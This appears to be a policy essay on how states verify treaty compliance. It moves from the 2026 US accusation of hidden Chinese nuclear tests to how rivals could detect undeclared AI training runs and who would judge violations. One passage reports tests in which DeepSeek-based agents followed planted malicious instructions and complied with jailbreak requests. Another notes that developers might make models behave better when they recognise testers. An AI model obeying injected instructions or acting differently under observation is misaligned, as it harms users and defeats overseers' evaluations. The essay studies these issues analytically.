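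China denied the charge without explaining the signal. Its ambassador did not address the accusation directly on 6 February, according to Japan Today (2026). Five days later a foreign ministry spokesman called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, note that China did not comment on the two seismic events. The accusation was politically useful to the Trump administration, because the president had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to conclude that the accusation is false.

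The US government may know more than it has published. UNITED24 Media cites a Washington Post report of 9 March that US intelligence agencies believe China conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw declined to say whether there was other intelligence. He later told the Geneva conference that he believed "more will be coming", but it is unclear from whom. As of October 2026, no one had independently confirmed the accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

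If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection, and the parties could question China through a formal consultation procedure. Osugi adds that members could give voluntary notice of large chemical explosions, which would remove some false alarms. An inspection now would be much less useful than one in the summer of 2020 would have been, because most of the radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months.

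### Earlier findings on Russian and Chinese tests

The accusation of February 2026 was much firmer than the State Department's earlier findings on China. Liang writes that in 2019 the department said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but it expressed only concern and did not find a violation. An "experiment" may involve no nuclear explosion, so the department was claiming very little. According to Rodgers and Bermudez, the department continued to raise concerns about activity at Lop Nur in its reports. They suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal. That might explain the stronger language, but it is speculation.

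The findings on Russia became firmer sooner. In the 2010 edition, the department reported "no indications" that any of the five recognised nuclear powers had broken its moratorium during the reporting period. In the 2019 edition, which covered 1995 to 2018, it said that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Both statements could be true, because the Russian tests may have fallen outside the earlier reporting period, or the agencies may have obtained new evidence or re-examined old evidence. But someone who relied on the 2010 edition would have thought the question was settled.

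In the 2020 executive summary, the department repeated the charge but admitted that it did not know "how many, if any," such experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. This admission makes the finding more credible, but outsiders still cannot check it, because a test with a yield of a few kilograms would be far too small for the international system to identify.

### What "zero yield" means

Whether such a small experiment breaks the test ban depends on what counts as a nuclear explosion. The CTBT bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define the term. American officials use a "zero-yield" standard, which is based on the chain reaction in a weapon.

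When an atom of plutonium or uranium splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes *k* further splits on average, the number of splits changes by a factor of *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is below 1, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out. If *k* is above 1, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows until the material blows apart. The American standard allows subcritical experiments and prohibits supercritical ones, however little energy they release.

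The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because even a subcritical experiment releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The standard actually limits the type of reaction. Compliance is also hard to check from outside, since experiments just above and just below the limit may look almost identical.

The Arms Control Association says that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Liang says the countries that negotiated the treaty had the same understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, say there is no international agreement on what counts as a nuclear test. Both views have some basis, because the governments may have reached an understanding during the negotiations without writing it into the treaty.

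The compliance reports have not made clear whether Russia had promised to meet a zero-yield standard. The 2019 edition, as Ford describes it, compared Russia's conduct with a zero-yield moratorium that the United States, Britain and France had adopted, and the 2020 summary referred to the "U.S. 'zero-yield' standard". By 2026 DiNanno was accusing Russia and China of breaking "their respective moratoria on yield-producing nuclear tests", which treats the standard as their own commitment.

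The definition of a nuclear explosion would matter less if China tested a device with a yield of several tens or hundreds of tonnes, because that would be a nuclear explosion under any reasonable definition. It matters a good deal for Russia, where the finding concerns supercritical experiments of unknown size. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five powers agree on a definition and visit each other's test sites. The definition would settle what each country had promised, but measurements at the sites would be needed to check compliance.

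### Which kinds of accusation held up

Accusations about large, visible objects have proved the most accurate. The main example is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet government eventually admitted was a violation. US officials could photograph it for years, and the Soviet Union could not remove it without the United States noticing.

American suspicions about hidden programmes have also sometimes proved right, but confirmation took years and usually came from people inside the country. The Soviet biological programme is one example, and chemical weapons are another. In January 1993 the US government drew attention to published claims that Moscow had developed a new nerve agent, one of those later known as novichoks, but said it did not have enough information to judge them. In March 2018 an attacker used a novichok in an attempted assassination in Britain, and the international chemical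 weapons organisation confirmed the identification of the substance. The United States and Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attack supported the claim that such agents existed, though the US government's caution in 1993 was justified on the evidence then available.

The record is worse for accusations about particular past events. Besides the yellow rain accusation, the United States claimed in its 1980s reports that Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons. Ford, writing as a US official, acknowledged that later joint measurements with the Soviet Union showed that the Soviets "had not been cheating". Analysts study such events after they are over, and may have only a few poor samples or one distant recording. But the United States was right about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Investigators could visit the city and use the victims' addresses and old weather records,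 whereas access to the alleged attack sites in Laos was never comparable.

Claims about intent are the hardest to check. The Reagan administration suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing a missile defence of its whole territory, and the admission about Krasnoyarsk did not confirm this. The purpose of the alleged Chinese test is as uncertain as its yield. The 2012 National Academies study suggested that tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Rodgers and Bermudez also consider it possible that a safety test produced an unexpected yield, as a US safety test did in 1957 when it accidentally produced 500 tonnes.

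DiNanno also claimed that the Chinese military hid its tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". Seismic records cannot show what Chinese officers believed, so the United States would need something like an intercepted message or a human source to support that claim. It has not released any such evidence.

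## What one state could learn about another's AI development

No international agreement yet limits how governments or companies train AI models. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, and American officials later suspected China of hiding one. They would have to show that a Chinese data centre had enough computing power for such a run and that somebody had used it for one. Intelligence agencies could establish the first much more easily than the second.

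During a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Similar chips then run the finished model for users, a process called inference. In both cases, an outside observer sees a large building that uses electricity and gives off heat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Most of the six need the suspected state's cooperation, so another state's unilateral finding would rest mainly on intelligence.

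In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that intelligence gathering would be enough. They think a state can learn in broad terms what another is investing in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute.

### Data centres and their power supply

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, provides the best public evidence of what satellite images can show. According to its *Methodology*, analysts can usually distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

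The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment. For one building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI believes that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

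Misidentifying equipment can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists one building at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia as operational in August 2026, partly because moving fans had left coloured marks in the image. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal footage from drones for the same purpose. A foreign government could hardly fly drones over a Chinese data centre, but it could use infrared satellite images. These would show that equipment was giving off heat, but not what it was being used to compute.

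A government that wanted to hide a site could make all this harder. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, and Chinese operators often put substations inside a building. Baker and colleagues add that a state could build underground or underwater, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise presents images as a useful independent check on permits and company statements, alongside other methods.

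Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. This figure does not measure how reliably concealed sites can be found, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and often finds them through news reports and company announcements. Many of the missing sites may be easy to find, while no one would announce a secret site.

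Electricity supply is another clue. A 300-megawatt site uses as much power as about 300,000 American homes, by the ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests combining signs such as grid connection requests, unusual electricity and water consumption, building permits and job advertisements. But most of the databases it names are American public records. A government hiding a data centre could keep such records secret, or give the site its own power station.

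Electricity has many other uses, so high consumption alone supports only a suspicion. Baker and colleagues think a record of a site's power draw might distinguish training from inference, because the two can use power differently. A state would need measurements from the site or its supply line to do this, and still could not tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one.

### Chip sales and smuggling

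Chip records can indicate how much computing power a country has in total, including at sites that satellites miss. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone. For China, the main unknowns are smuggled chips and domestic production.

Analysts can estimate the most AI chips a state could produce from its supply of the necessary parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China has difficulty making. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Legal sales could increase China's computing power much faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year would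 give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The United States would know about those sales because it licenses them.

A sales record identifies the first buyer, but the buyer can move or resell the chips. Smuggling prosecutions reveal some networks, but officials have to guess how many others they have missed. A developer can also use chips that never enter its country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that Chinese customers can rent advanced chips from cloud companies abroad, which do not publish how much they rent out. A count of chips inside China would miss this computing power, although the US government could in principle require American cloud companies to report it.

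### A 300-megawatt site

An example shows how far the physical evidence goes. Suppose satellite images reveal an undeclared data centre with 300 megawatts of IT power. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the site holds:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 214,000 chips

Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the operator uses 40 percent of this capacity, since chips spend some time waiting for data. The site then performs:

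214,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a second

At this rate a training run passes 10^26 FLOP in 13.5 days.

The assumptions roughly fit the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard of comparison. It draws up to 700 watts. To include the rest of the server and the network, we can multiply this by 1.74, a factor Epoch AI derived from a newer Nvidia system, which gives about 1.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Cooling and other building loads raise this to between 1.5 and 1.7 kilowatts, so 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure.

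The assumed speed is low for current practice because it corresponds to 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The H100's peak speed at 8 bits is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second.

Epoch AI also converts other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. Its *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents for 170 megawatts of IT power. Its *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 for 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 for 395 megawatts in 2028. The table applies these ratios to a 300-megawatt site, again at 40 percent use.

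| Equipment | H100-equivalents at 300 megawatts | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic (the example) | 214,000 | 13.5 days |
| H100s, 8-bit arithmetic | 214,000 | 6.8 days |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 143,000 | 10 days |
| Google chips, as at Omaha in 2026 | 252,000 | 5.8 days |
| Google chips, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 687,000 | 2.1 days |

If 300 megawatts were the total for the whole facility, these times would be about 1.3 times as long. If the power estimate were off by a factor of up to 1.4, the first figure could be between 10 and 19 days. Neither possibility matters much, because the site could pass the limit within three weeks in every case.

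The images still would not show that the operator had trained a model. It might have served users all year, or trained a model for two weeks and spent the other fifty on lawful work. American analysts had a similar doubt about the Soviet launch-control silos of 1973. Converting those silos to hold missiles would have required construction, whereas a data centre operator can switch from inference to training by running different software.

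Having the computing capacity for a prohibited training run therefore does not violate a limit on training. An undeclared site with enough chips would justify what the US compliance reports call a compliance concern. If the agreement also required states to declare every large data centre, as Baker and colleagues propose, the undeclared site would break that rule whatever its chips had computed, and satellite images might provide most of the proof. Negotiators who expected to rely on national intelligence would have good reason to include such a rule.

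### Intercepts and insiders

To learn how an operator used a data centre, a state would probably need the operator's communications, its computer records or help from a person who worked there. An intercepted message might contain the order to start a prohibited run, or an engineer's report on its progress. With access to the operator's computers, the state could obtain the training code and logs, which would be stronger evidence than any image.

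Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. A message may be boastful, mistaken or planted, or may describe a plan nobody carried out. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective national intelligence would be, and that third parties would find its results hard to verify. Publishing an intercept could also end access to the source, as in the dispute over Russia's cruise missile.

AI itself may make intercepts less useful. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood the information environment with noise and disinformation, so human sources will become more important. But it warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which may make human sources harder to run.

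A large AI project gives an intelligence service many people to approach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists probably omit people who built or maintained the data centres. An insider could explain the purpose of a run, which outsiders find hardest to establish. Vladimir Pasechnik explained the purpose of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been running for years.

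A government could restrict a prohibited run to a small, closely watched group, and only a few of them might need to know that it was prohibited. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential sources. People would still have to build the data centre and direct the work. A formal whistleblower programme could protect and reward employees who came forward, but the employees' own government would have to consent to their having regular contact with foreign officials.

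### Testing released models

Any government can test a model that a foreign company offers to the public, for instance to see whether it helps with cyberattacks. If an agreement required safeguards on public models, repeated tests might provide good evidence of a breach, and other governments could run the same tests without seeing secret intelligence.

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing a model's behaviour would not be enough. A state may use its most dangerous model only in secret. A developer may recognise the testers, from their questions or internet addresses, and make the model behave better for them. Tests of behaviour reveal little about a model's history. If a model helps with an attack, testers may not be able to tell whether someone removed its safeguards or the safeguards never worked.

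Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Testers can then examine the model on their own computers without alerting the developer. They can also count its parameters, which helps with estimating the size of the training run. For many common designs, a rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

A token is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token would pass 10^26 FLOP after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Testers can find the number of parameters in the published files, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of tokens. A very capable model might make them suspect a large training run, but the developer might instead have found a better method or copied from another model.

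### The chance of detection

Nobody has tested these methods together against a government trying to evade them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed such tests as future work, and Baker and colleagues were still calling for them a year later. Estimates of the chance of detection therefore rest mostly on judgment.

The most specific estimate comes from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a US–China agreement delays the creation of superhuman AI. The supplement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its countermeasures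 well. The project says that the estimate is substantially uncertain and that its members had different intuitions.

China might be unable to win an AI race in secret but still able to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP very easily. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones. But the median estimate for the covert project in the same discussion was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day at 40 percent use and 8-bit arithmetic.

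The estimate does not give the probability of finding a particular site, and the figure of 1.5 million does not account for later detection. The diverted chips would still need buildings and power. At Horinger's efficiency they would use about 3,100 megawatts, as much as ten sites like the one in the example. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, they would need about 650 megawatts. American agencies that missed the diversion could therefore still find the project, though their chance of doing so would shrink as chips became more efficient.

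A high probability of finding hidden sites would also not be enough. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator who wants to avoid detection will choose the easiest way to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre but a 10 percent chance of noticing a prohibited run in a declared one. If China wanted to cheat, it would use the declared data centre, and the chance of detection would be about 10 percent.

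### Changes that leave less to see

Limits on training runs are based on the assumption that a dangerous model needs a great deal of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threshold for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but only as a stand-in for danger. A better rule might require developers to prove that a model was safe, but according to the paper, too little is currently known about AI safety for that.

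As training software improves, the amount of computation used becomes a less reliable guide to how dangerous a system is. If a new training method achieved the same result with a tenth of the computation, the run in the example would need a 30-megawatt site for two weeks instead of a 300-megawatt one. Satellite images would not reveal the improvement, and Epoch AI says its search may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to split a training run across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so a state could not safely ignore the smaller ones.

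Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, usually takes much less computation than the original run. A developer could use it to specialise a model for military work or to remove its safeguards. Suppose the fine-tuning took 10^24 FLOP, 1 percent of the limit in the example. A thousand of the same chips could finish in about a month, using 1.4 megawatts. A small data centre could supply that much power, and a few engineers could do the work, so there would also be few insiders who could reveal it.

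The methods that Baker and colleagues describe mostly do not cover small-scale work. They think inspectors might verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could process the rest with very little computation. Some dangerous changes to a model might need only that remaining data, and the personnel-based methods and power sensors would probably miss them. Security features inside chips and taps on network traffic might detect such changes, but a foreign state could not secretly install either on a large scale.

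Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, is also hard to detect from outside. It gives the developer some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the computation that produced them. The stronger model's owner may have the best evidence in its records of unusual customer activity, but a careful developer could spread its questions over many accounts. Similarities between the two models' answers would support a suspicion of distillation but would not show who did it or whether a government ordered it.

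### How much inspection a state could accept

If intelligence can't show what a data centre computes, an inspector with access to the chips and the code might. But the suspected state would then have to worry about what else the inspector learned. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must make a state's weapons transparent enough to assure others that it is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's own security. When no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions, the states go on arming even though an agreement would cost them less.

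The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes a seminar in which Vaynman gave a reason for the second condition. Information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities, or targets for an attack. The Soviet government objected to inspection early on for a similar reason.

The trade-off is probably mild for the location and size of data centres. Rivals can already see most of the large ones, and Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than chip use. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

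The problem is much more severe for what happens inside a data centre. Measuring a missile does not give an inspector the missile, but a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copied them would have the model. The training code and data are valuable too. An inspector would need access to some of this material to confirm what the chips had computed. The same data centre may also serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency, so even an honest inspection could expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which governments want to restrain military competition without giving up a technology's civilian uses.

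Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict by limiting the information that leaves the inspection. Both governments would examine and secure a small computer cluster, and the suspected state would load its code and records into it. The cluster would run agreed tests and release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a simpler version with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could still break into current versions. Harack and colleagues think rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work.

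Such a cluster could test only the records that the suspected state provided. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the records were complete and that no other chips had done undeclared work. Intelligence such as a satellite image or an insider's report might help them identify which building to ask about. But the accusing state might expose its source by explaining why it had chosen that building.

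The main problem may be political rather than technical. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing in principle to make a deal before they can usefully discuss how to share information safely. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that the two problems are connected, since a government that expects inspectors to steal its best model has little reason to begin negotiating. Secure inspection would remove that objection but would not persuade a government that believed it could win the competition.

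## Who would judge compliance with an AI agreement

The United States and China have no binding agreement that limits AI, so neither can yet accuse the other of violating one. By late November 2026 they had a dialogue, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about military AI that the two governments describe differently.

### The state of US–China talks

The first formal talks between the US and China on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which cites four attendees, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

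The current dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. They held a first session and agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up the incident channel. The presidents' summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

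The two governments' accounts, which appear together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits neither side to anything beyond talking. But the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. This small difference shows how easily two governments can publish different versions of the same agreement.

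Neither the US nor China has defined an "incident". The consultant Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. By mid-November there was no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

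The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not take major military actions autonomously, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Even Bessent's version leaves unclear whether an officer must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

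Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of the technology (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The Chinese government wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, although it is willing to continue the bilateral dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Neither government is therefore an obvious sponsor for a joint inspectorate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

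The incident channel could still perform some of the SCC's functions. An American official could use it to ask, without alleging a breach, about an intrusion that seemed to come from a Chinese AI system. But the channel has no agreed rules for judging the answer.

The link with trade gives each side something to offer, as the START negotiations did in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. But it also makes technical complaints easy to trade for tariff concessions or to dismiss as bargaining tactics. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might collapse too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

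If the Shenzhen understanding on military AI counts as a political commitment on arms control, the State Department would have to assess China's "adherence" to it in the compliance report due in April 2027, even though the understanding has no published text. The law requiring the report applies less clearly to the dialogue and the channel, because the Treasury leads them as part of trade policy.

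### Three ways to divide the work

Proposals for a stronger agreement differ in who would collect the evidence, who would decide what it meant and who would respond to a violation.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. An international technical body would verify compliance, partly using intelligence from member states, and could inspect suspected sites. Members could take "protective actions" against a dangerous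 project, up to disabling the facility.

Other proposals would give more of the work to an international agency. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. That year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government's regulation met an international standard. Member countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries.

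The third approach needs no agreement. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rival states will watch one another's AI projects and respond to any bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could start with espionage and covert interference with a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

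| Proposal | Who collects evidence | Who decides | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | International technical body and member states | The coalition's institutions, though members can act on their own judgment | Members, if necessary by disabling a facility |
| International agency, as OpenAI's leaders describe it | The agency's inspectors | The agency | The agency for individual systems; unclear for a state that refuses |
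| Certification, as Trager and colleagues describe it | An organisation that audits governments | The same organisation | Members, through trade restrictions |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state's intelligence services | Each state | Each state, through sabotage |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low. The undeclared 300-megawatt site in the earlier example, which needed about 13.5 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, would reach 10^24 in about three and a quarter hours. Nobody could detect and stop a run that short, so the draft has to rely on controlling the chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would use around 22 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to distinguish it from the surrounding buildings. National intelligence could help find a large secret site, but members would need sales and manufacturing records to account for small clusters.

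The obvious political objection is that neither government would accept such limits. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not exist today, but argue that a draft is useful to have ready in case that changes. The right to take protective actions raises a harder problem, because a member could act on evidence that the international body had not confirmed. A slow collective decision would be worthless in a real emergency, which is a reason to allow such action. But the right would also let the most worried member decide when an emergency existed.

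An international agency would give small countries an assessment they could not make themselves, and it could inspect American and Chinese companies under the same rules. Its weakness is enforcement, as the slow response to the IAEA's 2003 report on North Korea showed. Certification is meant to solve this by setting a penalty in advance. But refusing to certify a large economy would be expensive for all its trading partners, so the auditors would face heavy pressure to approve it.

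The deterrence approach avoids these difficulties, since states already spy on one another and need nobody's permission to respond, but it lacks a workable definition of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states should make the escalation ladder clear, distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones and build data centres away from cities. These precautions are sensible, but the first two require rivals to discuss definitions and exchange information, so the approach would still need much of what an agreement would have to contain.

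A mistake would also be harder to correct. The United States asked about the Soviet launch-control silos and eventually dropped its suspicion. A government that secretly sabotaged a data centre it suspected would never have to show its evidence, and might never learn that the site had been serving hospitals.

### National judgments already under way

Governments are already publishing judgments on foreign AI without a treaty. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common method of evading safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly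 malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These tests are easier to check than most compliance findings. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can repeat them. But CAISI chose the tests and the American models for comparison, and it belongs to a department that promotes American industry. Its results also do not establish a violation, because China had not promised the United States that Chinese models would resist such requests.

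Evidence for accusations of copying is harder to access. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It relied partly on information from OpenAI, which could see activity on its own service but also competes with DeepSeek. An accuser in AI may therefore depend on a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, whereas the government's own satellites and sensors supplied most of the evidence in the US–Soviet disputes.

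Chip smuggling is the most developed area because US export law defines what is illegal. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in 2026, told a Senate committee that other suppliers had probably smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the administration would investigate whether and how restricted chips had reached unauthorised recipients (Голос Америки's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*).

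These judgments differ from treaty findings in several ways:

- They apply American law or American test standards, and not an obligation that China has accepted.
- Their targets are usually companies or individuals, so they may leave open what the Chinese government knew or ordered.
- The United States has no duty to consult China first or to explain how it tried to resolve the matter.
- The response is usually commercial, such as an export restriction or a place on a trade blacklist.

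A criminal charge can give the accused more protection than a compliance report, since a prosecutor must prove it in court and the defendant can challenge the evidence. The government can restrict exports without such a test. In November the Commerce Department tightened controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue with China and has publicly called Chinese models "dangerous". A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that a complaint from him was only about safety.

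China also makes its own judgments. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical proof, so outsiders had little to check, as is often the case with American findings.

### One suspected site under three procedures

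Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every large data centre and every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and American satellites found an undeclared 300-megawatt site in China. The table compares how the case might proceed under three procedures. The time limits come from the law on the compliance report, the rules of START's joint commission, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections.

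| | Public national report | Confidential joint commission | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3½ to 15½ months from detection to publication | Up to about 47 days from complaint to end of session | About 9 days from notice to end of inspection, then up to 30 days for the report |
| Evidence disclosed | An image and a power estimate, to everyone | The image, coordinates and perhaps more, to China only | Whatever the United States gives the inspectors, who might keep some of it from China |
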